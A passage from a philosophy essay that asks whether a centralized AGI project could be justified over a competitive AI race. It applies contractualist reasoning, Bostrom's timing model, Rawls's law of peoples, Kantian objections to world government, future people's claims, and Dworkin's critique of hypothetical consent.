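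An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints as Steuwer suggests compares the other two rows. The persecuted person has a complaint of 5 against the project, while everyone else has a complaint of only 2 against a race. Her complaint is the strongest, so she can reject the principle. The ex post view discounts her complaint for the chance that no tyranny arises, but not for the chance that the rulers would have chosen a different victim.

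Both verdicts become hard to accept when the number of victims changes. On the ex ante view, the project remains the better choice unless a tyranny would persecute more than about 29% of the population. On the ex post view, a single victim is enough to rule out the project, even if it gives eight billion other people a better chance of survival. Scanlon later suggested that many smaller complaints can counterbalance a larger one, which would soften the ex post result. An ex post contractualist who did not discount complaints at all would reach no verdict, since a race could also produce victims of tyranny.

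On Steuwer's view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on whether anything has already settled who the victims would be. If the project's future leaders have a secret list of enemies, the people on it have a much stronger complaint than everyone else, even if they don't know about the list. If the choice of victims depends on later events that are truly random, each person can complain only about her small share of the risk. Rulers tend to persecute people for their religion, ethnicity or politics rather than at random, so a tyranny would probably resemble Dust more than Wheel.

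Suikkanen's view would add complaints on both sides. People who escaped persecution could still object to having lived for years in danger of it, and survivors of an AI race could object that developers had exposed them to a 20% risk of death.

### Whether everyone starts with the same prospects

The ex ante argument for the project assumes everyone faces the same chances. But the people in Scanlon's test know who they are, so a dissident who is sure the project's leaders would persecute her can place herself in the table's last row from the start. Even on the ex ante view, she has a complaint of 5 against the project, for the same reason that the 1,000 identified children can complain about vaccine 3. A defender who relies on equal prospects must therefore show that the project would not endanger any identifiable group much more than others.

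People also differ in how long they can wait for superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when its launch would give people alive today the longest expected lives, leaving aside the claims of future generations. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy person in their early twenties, which is about 0.07% and corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

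(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The launch therefore breaks even at a risk of about 97%. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence will defeat ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. Both numbers are far above the usual risk estimates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median expert forecasts of human extinction often lie around 5%, although it uses 15% for a wider range of catastrophes that includes permanent loss of control.

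Comparing an immediate launch with no launch does not help much in choosing between a race and a project, since both aim to build superintelligence eventually. Bostrom's next model is more useful because it allows for delay. Safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, but some people die before it happens. The best time to wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

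Here *p* is the risk of an immediate launch and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. In the model, the yearly death rate is 1/40 before the launch (*m*₀) and 1/1,400 after a successful one (*m*₁). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help. When the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is only about eight months. The first year of research would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, but the chance of dying during that year would reduce people's chance of benefiting by almost exactly as much. If the initial risk is 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years.

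Most people are more cautious than these calculations assume. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom models this caution by giving extra years less value the longer a person already expects to live. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows the effect when life after the launch is twice as good, people discount future years by 3%, and research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Under these assumptions, caution lengthens the best delay from nothing to 1.1 years if the initial risk is 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years if it is 50%.

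Buchak's rule allows for greater caution. If we square the probability of surviving, as in the earlier examples, the break-even risk in the simple model falls from 97% to about 83%. In some cases caution greatly changes the length of a delay, but under these assumptions it does not justify giving up superintelligence altogether.

### Who gains most from speed

People differ widely around the average of 40 years. Suppose again that the initial risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of nearly 13 years for a young person who expects to live another 60 years, and no delay for someone who is ill and expects to live only five more. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable generally have reason to want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people do. They have less to lose if it goes wrong, and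 many of them cannot wait until it is safer.

Bostrom adds that society should launch sooner still if it gives priority to the worst-off. This is a problem for anyone who supports a cautious project to protect the most vulnerable, since many of them would do better under a faster one. The conclusion depends on who counts as worst off, however. If living to about 70 matters most, the young have more to lose from a dangerous launch, and the best delay becomes considerably longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill, in pain or lonely, which superintelligence might change.

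If a single project went slower than a race, the people who died waiting would have a complaint. Suppose a race would launch superintelligence today with a 20% risk of extinction, while a project would take a year longer and reduce the risk to 10%. Suppose also that a successful launch would cure everyone still alive, and leave aside the risk of tyranny. A healthy person has an 80% chance of a long life under the race and almost a 90% chance under the project. A patient who is certain to die within the year has an 80% chance under the race and none under the project. If we measure complaints by the lost chance of a long life, the patient's complaint against the project is about eight times as strong as the healthy person's complaint against the race.

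Discounting for risk does not help the project answer a patient whose doctors already know that she is dying. Like the patient who would die during a halt, she could reject the delay if we compared her complaint with each other person's separately. But the delay would prevent far more deaths than it would cause. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, while a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction prevents about 800 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

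A defender of the slower project could allow the number of people affected to matter, as Scanlon now does, or deny, as James does, that missing a benefit always gives someone a complaint. The patient would die of an illness that the project did not cause, whereas a race could kill people who would otherwise have lived. It is also generous to assume that an immediate launch would save her, because new treatments need trials and take time to supply to the whole world. If it probably would not save her, her complaint is weaker. In any case, her complaint applies to any equally long delay, whoever causes it.

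A single project could keep postponing its launch, which is a particular danger for people who are waiting. Bostrom observes that the people who control the launch may always be neither very old nor very ill, and so have reason to wait. When the planned date arrives, they or their successors may postpone it again. Competition would probably prevent this from continuing indefinitely, but a dominant project or an international body with wide discretion over timing would face no such pressure.

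However, a centralized project need not be slow throughout. In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. Researchers learn most about safety during that pause, because they can test the actual system. MacAskill's proposed coalition would follow a similar plan, speeding up at first so that it could slow down later. If it reached the dangerous stage early enough, it could pause there and still launch no later than developers in a race would.

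### Criticisms of the model

Jan Kulveit, commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that people want more than additional years of good life. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives works in both directions, since people also want their parents to survive. He agrees that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis. He thinks the interests of existing people are worth studying separately because they are one part of a plausible moral view, but he does not claim that they are all that matters.

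In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues that most people would refuse to take anything like the model's risks for a long life, and might refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He is also angry that Bostrom does not mention consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but he thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build it. This requirement would apply to a centralized project as much as to a race.

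The model also overstates how many lives would be lost to a short delay. Its assumed death rate of 2.5% a year fits an average of 40 remaining years only if the risk of death does not rise with age. In fact, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the population a year, so a one-year pause would lead to roughly a third as many deaths as the model implies.

The model also omits tyranny, which matters more for the choice between a race and a project. It allows only for death or a long, good life, but medicine that extended everyone's life would also extend the lives of a tyrant's victims. Suppose that each year of persecution is half as bad as a normal year is good. A 5% chance of enduring this for 1,400 years would be as bad, in expectation, as losing 35 normal years, which is close to the 40 years a person can expect without superintelligence.

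The 97% figure means only that, on the model's assumptions, a launch at any lower risk would increase life expectancy. Bostrom has replied to critics that it does not describe an acceptable risk, and his paper states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Anyone who uses the figure to argue against a slower project must therefore argue separately that life expectancy is the right measure of people's complaints, and that some people may take this gamble on behalf of everyone else.

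Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in the model could also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill a random 97% of humanity and give the other 3% very long lives would score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. Each person has the same prospects in both cases, so on Frick's version of the ex ante view each person has the same complaint. But most people would be horrified by a plan to kill nearly eight billion people for the benefit of the rest. Bostrom answers that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that egalitarians may object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

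## Who the imagined parties are: individuals, peoples and future generations

The comparisons so far have counted everyone alive today, usually as members of one population. Rawls designed the original position for the citizens of a single society, and later had representatives of peoples choose the rules for relations between societies. His critics put every individual in the world behind one veil of ignorance. People not yet born may also have claims. A defender who says that "people" would accept a centralized project has to say which people, because these groups would not all give the same answer.

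### The citizens of one country

Rawls first imagines a closed society, which people enter only by birth and leave only by death. Everyone behind the veil belongs to the same country, so if Americans judged a US government AGI project this way, each would know that she was American.

The invented figures from the earlier comparisons illustrate how much this matters. With life under tyranny valued at −50, the race had an expected utility of 72.5 and the project 67.5. Now suppose that citizens of the project's home country would keep their vote and share in the proceeds if it came to dominate the world, so that their lives had a utility of 60 in the 15% of cases where the project ends in tyranny. Suppose also that the home country has 4% of the world's population, roughly the American share.

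| Person choosing | Race | National project |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen of the home country | 72.5 | **84** |
| A foreigner | **72.5** | 67.5 |
| Someone who does not know her country | **72.5** | 68.2 |

The home country's citizens would accept the project and foreigners would refuse it. Someone who did not know which country was hers would also refuse it, unless the home country had more than about 30% of the world's population. If she followed the cautious version of Buchak's rule, the threshold would be about a third.

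Rawls would not treat the citizens' agreement as sufficient. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he says that principles for a single society can justify its police and courts, but do not by themselves give it a right to go to war. A government has only the war powers that a reasonable law between peoples would allow. By the same reasoning, an agreement among Americans behind a veil of ignorance might support merging American laboratories, but it could not establish that the merged project may shut down a Chinese one.

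### Representatives of peoples

Rawls uses the original position a second time to find the rules that should govern relations between societies. Each party now represents a people, meaning a society with a reasonably just government that its citizens control. He later includes "decent" peoples, which are not liberal but respect human rights. A representative does not know her people's territory, population, natural resources, wealth or relative strength, so she cannot tell whether she is choosing for the United States or for Iceland.

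Rawls thinks the representatives would adopt eight familiar principles of international law. Under these principles, peoples are free and independent, and are equal parties to the agreements that bind them. They keep treaties, do not intervene in one another's affairs, and go to war only in self-defence. They also respect human rights, limit how they fight, and help societies whose circumstances prevent decent government. The representatives debate how to interpret the principles, but Rawls does not give them a list of rival theories to choose from.

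Representatives of peoples would reject utilitarianism, because no people would agree to a basic rule under which another people's gains could outweigh its own hardships. This makes them harder to satisfy than an individual who does not know which country is hers. That individual might accept a project run by a coalition with 40% of the world's population, even though the other 60% would risk a tyranny worse than death. A representative who insisted on equality between peoples would refuse it.

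The representatives could still accept some kinds of international project. Rawls expects them to set up cooperative organisations, in which larger peoples contribute more and receive more. In grave cases, an idealised United Nations might use force against a government that violated human rights. An AGI project open to every people could be such an organisation. MacAskill's proposed coalition fits less well, because the United States, with 52% of the votes, could outvote all the other members together, and the coalition's ban on outside training runs would bind peoples who had never joined.

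A defender could appeal to the right of self-defence, arguing that a country training a system that might kill everyone endangers every other country. If the danger were clear enough, this might justify stopping the training, but it would not justify governing the country afterwards.

### Whether Kant's objection survives stable rule

The representatives would not accept a world state, by which Rawls means a single regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. Like Kant, he thinks it would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife as regions tried to win their freedom. Kant reasoned that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a "soulless despotism" eventually collapses into anarchy.

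Technology could make part of this prediction false. In Kant's time, orders from a distant capital took weeks to arrive, and local officials could ignore them. The automated surveillance and security that Bostrom and colleagues describe would work equally well at any distance and would need few local officials. If an AGI project became a world government, as MacAskill fears, it might therefore face no serious rebellion.

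Stability would remove the danger of civil strife but not the danger of despotism. That despotism would also be worse than Kant expected, because the kind he described came to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports the fear that a world government could become an "inescapable tyranny" that made humanity serve the government's interests. A defender might reply that rulers who do not fear rebellion have less reason to oppress people, but they would also have less reason to listen to them.

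Kleingeld (2006), in *Defending the Plurality of States*, finds a different objection in Kant, which does not depend on how a world state would turn out. Kant thought that individuals living without a state may force one another to join one or keep away. Kleingeld argues that states may not do the same to each other, because the citizens of a state already make laws together, which she calls political autonomy, and forcing their state into a larger one would override it.

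Kleingeld imagines a group of people who found state X. Others dislike its laws, go off into the woods and later found state Y. If X then forces Y into a world republic, the people of Y have to live under X's idea of justice. This wrongs them even if X means well. It would wrong them even if a despot ruled Y, because people who want to be rid of a despot may not want to join the state that removes him. Kleingeld's objection protects citizens more than governments. As *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) explains, Kant did not think a state's rights were independent of the rights of the individuals in it.

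Her main example of the mistake is Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian baron who joined the French Revolution. Cloots argued that separate states leave humanity under a permanent threat of war, so all individuals should live under one republic. He supported France's wars as a way to create it. When the neighbouring peoples did not welcome the French army, he concluded that despotism had impaired their judgment and that France would have to liberate them first and educate them afterwards. Defenders of centralization make a similar claim when they say that foreigners would accept the project if they understood it.

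In 1988 the philosopher Thomas Carson proposed that the great powers could agree on a world government and compel everyone else to join. Kleingeld also criticises this proposal, because the people compelled would lose all political autonomy. The same objection would apply to a coalition that used AGI to impose its rule on non-members, however stable or generous that rule was.

This objection applies to forced membership, not to world government as such. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant says that reason requires a growing state of nations that eventually includes the whole world, and he proposes a league as a substitute because states refuse to join. If every people freely joined an AGI project, knowing that it might come to govern them, Kleingeld's argument would not apply.

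### Every individual in the world

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge reject the separate stage for peoples and would apply Rawls's reasoning to all individuals at once, because a person's country is as much an accident of birth as her class or sex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beitz gives state boundaries only "a merely derivative significance". Buchanan (2000) argues in *Rawls's Law of Peoples* that even representatives of peoples would choose different principles if they took into account the global basic structure, the worldwide counterpart of the institutions that shape a single society. An AGI project that ran most of the world's economy would be a large part of that structure, so the parties would want rules about who controlled it and who benefited.

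Individuals behind a global veil have less reason than representatives of peoples to value national independence for its own sake. They might also tolerate unequal votes. *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* points out that Rawls was willing to give educated citizens extra votes if this led to better government that made the other liberties of the uneducated sufficiently more secure. By similar reasoning, individuals might accept an American majority on the project's board if it made everyone much safer. Peoples would be harder to persuade because, on Rawls's account, they also want other peoples to recognise them as equals.

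Beitz and Pogge nevertheless reject a world state. Pogge would leave final authority with states in some areas and give it to central bodies with enforcement powers in others. An agency that could only stop dangerous training runs would fit this scheme, but a project with a decisive strategic advantage would not, because no state could make it stay within its area.

Liberal philosophers have usually argued that problems such as war, poverty and environmental damage do not require a world government. A defender of centralization can say that an AI race is different. Individuals behind the global veil would then have to compare the risks, as in the earlier examples, and they would accept a stable world government if it was also very likely to be just. Some people would still lose. Michael Walzer argues that certain cultures and most orthodox religions can survive only with a degree of separation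 that a global state would not permit, and anyone behind the veil might turn out to belong to one of them.

### Parties who do not know their generation

Rawls's parties all live at the same time, rather than including everyone who will or could ever live. They do not know when they live, a condition Rawls introduced to deal with saving for later generations. A generation that knew its place in history could use up everything it inherited, because later generations cannot retaliate. The parties must instead choose a rate of saving that they would want earlier generations to have followed.

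This limit matters for AGI because the choice affects how many people will live. If a party knows that she lives at some time, she knows that no earlier extinction prevented her birth. An extinction can kill her only if she belongs to the generation it strikes, but she could be born under a lasting tyranny in any generation after it begins. If generations were the same size and a tyranny lasted for ten of them, it would have ten times as many victims as an extinction. Rawls's way of including future people therefore strengthens the case against tyranny more than the case against extinction.

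If the parties might also be people who will never be born, extinction becomes by far the greater loss. But they would then have reason to support almost any policy that created more people with lives worth living, a conclusion many philosophers find hard to accept.

Parfit's non-identity problem complicates the complaints of future victims of tyranny. A choice as large as whether to centralize AI development changes who meets whom and which children they have. The people born under the tyranny would not otherwise have existed, so if their lives are worth living (a utility of 20, say), it is unclear that the choice has made them worse off. Their complaint is much clearer if their lives are not worth living (a utility of −50, say).

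### Why contractualists give future people weak claims

Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author discuss possible people in Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*. They ask whether a contractualist should donate to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides mosquito nets, or to work that slightly reduces the risk of human extinction. They take the ex ante view of people's claims.

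In one of their examples, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average and helping Amy only half a life, but Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as any other person's, so a contractualist should probably help her. Fischer and his co-author then apply this reasoning to people who do not exist yet. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so one couple could have some 700 quadrillion genetically different children. Each possible person has almost no chance of being born, and so has almost no claim to our help.

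Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, reaches a similar result without relying on the improbability of anyone's birth. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future should be a moral priority. Curran grants that future people have the same kinds of claims as we do. In her example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients who are otherwise certain to die or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but it would reduce each person's risk of death by only one in two million.

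The ex post view is no more favourable to the 100 million. The catastrophe would kill either all of them or nobody, so there is no outcome in which Arthur saves 50 people. He could expect to save about that many if they faced separate risks. Curran discounts each person's possible complaint of death by 99.99995% because the research barely changes the probability of the catastrophe. She thinks most attempts to help distant generations have this structure, because we can seldom be confident of influencing the far future.

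### What this means for a centralized project

Someone who adds up expected lives can make a very strong case for any project that reduces the risk of extinction. Curran cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that, on very conservative assumptions, at least 100 trillion people are still to come. With that many people, reducing the risk by one in a million would save 100 million lives on average, which might seem to outweigh almost any burden on the project's subjects. A contractualist cannot argue this way, because people who are never born have no complaint and the tiny claims of possible people do not add up to a large one.

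A contractualist case for centralization must therefore rest mainly on substantially reducing the risk that people now alive face during their lifetimes. Such a case is possible. Fischer and his co-author concede that work against AI extinction would take priority over malaria nets if the risk to living people were high enough and the work reduced it enough. They assume that such work typically reduces the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. The project in the worked comparison reduces it by ten percentage points, a thousand times as much. If the true reduction were closer to a hundredth of a point, the people subject to the project would have by far the stronger complaint.

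Future people's complaints against a permanent tyranny may be stronger than Curran's argument suggests. She considers their claims weak because our influence on the far future is so unreliable, but a project that could keep itself in power indefinitely would influence it very reliably. The technology that answers half of Kant's objection to world government would therefore also give later generations a stronger complaint against such a government, at least if their lives would be bad enough to avoid the non-identity problem.

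### Replies on behalf of future people

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people already have rights because they are "expected persons" who will probably exist. Suppose we choose trivial benefits for ourselves over measures that would protect people living two thousand years from now from climate change. Floris thinks we wrong those people now, even if a later generation solves the problem before it harms them. He compares them to the dead, whose wishes we can respect although they no longer exist. He holds that future people's rights are weaker than ours, but that respecting them should still be a key moral priority.

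If Floris is right, the project's organisers would owe future people protection from tyranny and other serious harms, but it does not follow that they would owe anyone the chance to be born. A defender who wants to count extinction as a wrong to future people must also claim that they are owed that chance.

Another reply is that the contractualist results are too implausible to accept. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. The government can either remove the danger or pay to treat one dying man, Donald. Removing the danger would save 5,000 lives on average, yet her reasoning seems to require the government to treat Donald.

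Curran suggests that governments can justify disaster prevention as a whole programme, since over many volcanoes and floods they can expect to save somebody. She admits that a useless measure could then gain support merely by being part of a useful programme. This defence would also do little to help a centralized AGI project, because the world will probably go through the transition to AGI only once. She also points out that evacuation plans reliably save lives whenever a disaster happens. The project's defenders could use this second defence if they showed that the project's pauses and tests would reliably prevent misalignment.

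Curran acknowledges that readers may take her results as evidence against theories that refuse to add up claims. She suspects that no theory can both protect one person from being outweighed by many trivial benefits and allow us to guard against unlikely catastrophes. A defender could respond by adding up claims, but would then have to explain why the claims of the many should not also outweigh those of a small group that the project persecuted.

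Defenders can also appeal to living people's own reasons to care about later generations, which Curran's argument does not cover. Many people's work would lose much of its point if humanity ended soon after them, and parents want their children to have a future. A contractualist can count these reasons because they are personal, but their strength depends on how much the future matters to each living person. They would be no stronger if the future held a quadrillion people instead of a billion.

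## The objection that hypothetical consent binds no one

A defender who has shown that people would accept a centralized project under fair conditions still needs the second premise, that the organisers may then impose the project on people who have never agreed to it. Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known reason to reject this premise in *The Original Position* (1973). He granted that everyone behind the veil of ignorance would choose Rawls's principles, but asked why that should matter to people who have made no such choice.

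### The painting

A contract gives the parties a reason to keep it, apart from their reasons for making it. Someone who miscalculates and signs a bad deal may still have to honour it. A hypothetical contract gives no such reason because, as Dworkin puts it, it is "no contract at all".

In his main example, the owner of a painting does not know on Monday what it is worth and would sell it for $100, but nobody offers. On Tuesday she learns that it is valuable. A buyer cannot go to court on Wednesday and make her sell it for $100 on the ground that she would have agreed on Monday, even though she was lucky that nobody asked her then.

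Like the owner on Monday, people behind the veil choose without knowing things that actual people know. On the invented figures used earlier, a single project improves the prospects of someone who does not know how a tyranny would treat her, but worsens those of a dissident whom the tyranny would persecute. The organisers could truthfully tell the dissident that she would have accepted the project behind the veil. She could reply that she now knows the tyranny would persecute her, and that nobody ever asked for her consent.

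Dworkin explains the point by distinguishing antecedent from actual interests. It is in a person's antecedent interest to bet on the horse with the best odds, even if it loses, and in her actual interest to bet on the horse that wins, even if the bet was silly when she made it. Suppose she has a ticket on a horse that nobody expects to win. Before the race, it might be in her antecedent interest to sell the ticket for twice what she paid. It does not follow that someone may take it from her at that price when the horse is about to win.

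This also limits Frick's defence of the ex ante view, which is that we can tell each vaccinated child we did what was best for them, given what we knew. A vaccination is over in a moment, but an AGI project might govern people for decades, and its leaders would learn who was losing from it. They could tell the dissident that starting the project was best for her, given what anyone knew at the time, but they could not say the same about keeping her under it once they knew she was losing from it.

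### A power that nobody has used

The objection rests on the nature of consent. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes giving consent as using a normative power, an ability to change what people may or must do. A householder who invites a stranger to dinner makes it permissible for him to enter her home. A power has this effect only when someone uses it. A governor who would have pardoned a prisoner if she had read his file has not pardoned him. Similarly, Enoch notes, a thirsty person gains nothing from water that would have been there under other conditions.

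The power to consent gives people control over their own affairs, so it matters who uses it. The owner of a painting may turn down a generous offer or accept a poor one. If other people could treat her as having agreed whenever she had good reason to agree, she would no longer have the right to decide for herself, even though she would still get the benefits of sensible decisions. The organisers of an AGI project who relied on hypothetical consent would be using this power on behalf of eight billion people.

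Dworkin thinks that what people would have agreed to is sometimes relevant. A doctor may give blood to an unconscious man who would consent if he were awake, because the man's will already favours the transfusion when the doctor acts. The owner of the painting, by contrast, is refusing to sell when the buyer wants to force her.

### Whether the agreement does any work

Dworkin also argues that the reasons for agreeing make the agreement redundant. In his example, two people playing poker find that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing in the hand, but the other refuses because she knows she is about to win. The first player says she would certainly have agreed to this solution if they had discussed it before the game. He may be right, but his point is that the solution is so fair that only someone with a winning hand could object to it. If she could show that it was unfair, her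 hypothetical agreement would give him no further argument.

Sometimes a person's hypothetical agreement does not even suggest that the terms are fair. A player might have accepted a bad rule before a game because she badly wanted to play. Similarly, a small country might accept almost any terms from the leading AGI project for fear of exclusion. Its agreement would then reflect its weak bargaining position more than the fairness of the terms.

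Enoch sets out the redundancy charge as a formal argument. Applied to a centralized project, it runs:

1. The project is permissible because people would accept it.
2. People would accept it because of certain facts, for example that it halves the risk of extinction.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second holds because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. The project is therefore permissible because of those facts.
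5. People's hypothetical acceptance therefore does nothing to make it permissible.

Together, the two objections form a dilemma, which Enoch bases on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Consent may matter because it expresses a person's will or because it reveals her reasons. Hypothetical consent cannot express her will, since she has not decided anything. If it reveals her reasons, we can appeal to those reasons directly. Enoch defends hypothetical consent in some cases, and David Estlund defends a version he calls normative consent. But the dilemma is especially hard to answer when "would consent" means "would consent if rational", as it often does in politics.

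A defender of centralization could accept that hypothetical consent is redundant and argue from the facts alone. If halving the risk of extinction is enough to justify the project, the defender does not need anyone's agreement, actual or hypothetical. But the defender can then no longer say that the project respects people's own decisions. Someone who values her independence more than a lower risk will want to know why the risk should count for more, and telling her that she would have agreed does not explain why.

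### Whether Scanlon's test escapes both objections

Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, so his test does not depend on anyone having actually consented. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that Dworkin's first objection therefore does not apply to Scanlon's moral theory. Most moral principles do not depend on consent. A mugger cannot excuse himself by saying he never agreed to the rule against assault, so a theory of right and wrong does not fail just because the agreement it describes never took place.

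The redundancy charge is harder for Scanlon to avoid. In his example of the transmitter room, a critic can say that we must rescue Jones because he is in agony, and that Jones's ability to reject a principle adds nothing. The agreement may be redundant, but Scanlon's test still provides a way to compare reasons. Two people can agree on how much Jones is suffering and how much the viewers are enjoying the match, yet disagree about whether to interrupt the broadcast, because one adds up the viewers' enjoyment and the other does not.

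According to Stark, the first objection does apply when philosophers use Scanlon's test to justify political power. Thomas Nagel proposes using it this way, with "enforced conformity" replacing "unforced general agreement" in Scanlon's formula. Stark replies that the difference is crucial, because a moral theory gives people reasons to act well voluntarily, whereas a state forces them to comply, and showing that people have reasons to do something does not show that anyone may force them to do it.

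Stark's warning is important, but she separates morality from politics too sharply. Using force is an act, so moral principles apply to it. The candidate principle permits one project to stop its rivals, so if it passed Scanlon's test, the defender would not need a further argument that the project may use force against them.

For a follower of Scanlon, then, the lack of actual consent matters mainly to the first premise, as one of the complaints that might defeat the principle. A defender who turns to Scanlon still has to answer the objection, but earlier in the argument.

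### Rawls's reply

Rawls agreed that hypothetical agreements cannot bind anyone. *A Theory of Justice* gives his reason for caring about them anyway, in a passage that Dworkin quotes. The conditions built into the original position "are ones that we do in fact accept", or could come to accept after reflection. For example, most people think that being rich is not a good reason to favour principles that benefit the rich. The veil of ignorance expresses this conviction by hiding from the parties how much money they have. The thought experiment combines many such convictions and helps us see what follows from them.

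On this reading, Rawls can accept the conclusion of the redundancy argument. Our own beliefs about fairness, rather than an imaginary agreement, commit us to his principles. The organisers of an AGI project could say to a critic, "You already think that nobody should design institutions to suit their own country, and that belief implies a single project." This is a better argument than telling her what she would have signed, but it works only on people who hold the belief. Someone who thinks her government should put its own citizens first does not contradict herself by rejecting the project.

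The defender might add that the veil hides only information that people should not use. Actual people know more than the parties do, but if they may not rely on the extra knowledge, it gives them no ground for objecting. Dworkin replies that if the choices the veil prevents are obviously unfair, we can reject them for that reason and do not need the veil. If they are not obviously unfair, the veil does more than exclude unfairness. It changes what is in people's interests, so we cannot assume that actual people share the parties' interests.

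Both halves of this dilemma apply to AGI. The founder of a leading laboratory may oppose a single project because he expects to win the race. His expectation is not a good reason to expose everyone else to the race, and we can say so without imagining a contract. The dissident also relies on knowledge that the veil would hide, namely that the project's leaders are hostile to people like her. But she wants the same safety from persecution that other people already have, not an advantage over them, so nobody can dismiss her objection as special pleading.

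Dworkin himself finds the original position persuasive and wants to explain why. He starts from the fact that a contract gives every party a veto, since it requires everyone's agreement. A veto makes sense in a theory based fundamentally on rights that individuals are entitled to protect, but not in one based fundamentally on a goal, such as the greatest average welfare, because one person could then block whatever served the goal best. He concludes that Rawls's theory rests on a right to equal concern and respect in the design of political institutions, and that the veil tests proposed institutions by preventing anyone from favouring people like themselves.

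If Dworkin is right, some arguments for centralization cannot rely on the idea of a contract. A defender who says that humanity's survival outweighs every individual objection is arguing from a goal. She would override anyone who vetoed the project, so she cannot also claim that it rests on terms everyone would accept.

### Stark's reply

Stark accepts that hypothetical consent creates no duties. If someone weeds her garden without asking and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to that price, she owes him nothing. But she argues that hypothetical consent doesn't have to create duties to be useful to philosophers, because whether a political arrangement is justified is a separate question from whether particular people must obey it. An American can think that Canada has a legitimate government without having a duty to obey most of its laws. Stark argues that hypothetical consent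 can make principles legitimate, but that any duty to follow them must have another source.

She uses "legitimate" to mean only that the principles are justified, which is a weaker claim than that anyone has a right to exercise power over particular people. In this sense, a centralized project would be legitimate if suitably idealized people would choose the principles it operated on.

She also rejects the redundancy charge. On her interpretation of Rawls, certain principles are just because ideal choosers would pick them, whereas critics assume the choosers would pick them because they are already just. On that view, the facts listed in step 2 of the redundancy argument could not justify the project by themselves, because they are relevant only through the part they play in a fair choice.

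Stark illustrates this in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy* with the card game Hearts. A common rule forbids players to play a heart on the first trick, so that nobody loses the hand immediately through an unlucky deal. The rule seems reasonable because it makes the game depend more on skill, and good players would choose it for that reason. But neither God nor nature has given card games a purpose, so Stark thinks skill is a reasonable aim only because good players want the games to test it. She believes the same is true of politics if we assume that people have equal moral standing, so nobody may coerce others merely for her own ends, and that there is no independent order of value by which we could judge what is just.

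Many philosophers reject the second assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* describes hypothetical tests, including Scanlon's, as ways to discover objective moral principles. If so, the test is evidence for those principles, and the redundancy charge applies again. The assumption is also harder to accept for AGI than for card games, since few people would say that human extinction is bad only because ideal choosers would avoid it. It is more plausible for questions with no independently correct answer, such as how to divide a project's profits or board votes. Hypothetical consent may therefore help justify a particular constitution for a project without doing much to show that the world needs such a project.

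Even if Stark is right about everything, her reply does not rescue the second premise, because she defends hypothetical consent by giving up the claim that it justifies force. She holds that a state may force people to follow a justified rule only if they have an obligation to follow it, and that hypothetical consent cannot create that obligation.

### A good project and a project with rights over you

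*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons, 1999) explains why it is tempting to expect hypothetical consent to establish more than it can. Simmons distinguishes a state's justification, which is whether it is a good thing to have, from its legitimacy, which is whether it has rights over a particular person. A business may be efficient, generous, useful to its clients and good for the world, but that does not entitle it to bill someone who never became a client.

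For Simmons, a legitimate state has an exclusive right to impose duties on its subjects, a right to have those duties carried out, and a right to coerce subjects who don't comply. It acquires these rights through its actual dealings with each person, above all through her consent, so it can be legitimate for some of the people it governs and illegitimate for others. An AGI project might likewise have authority over engineers who had freely signed contracts with it but none over a Kenyan farmer, even if it protected both equally well from extinction.

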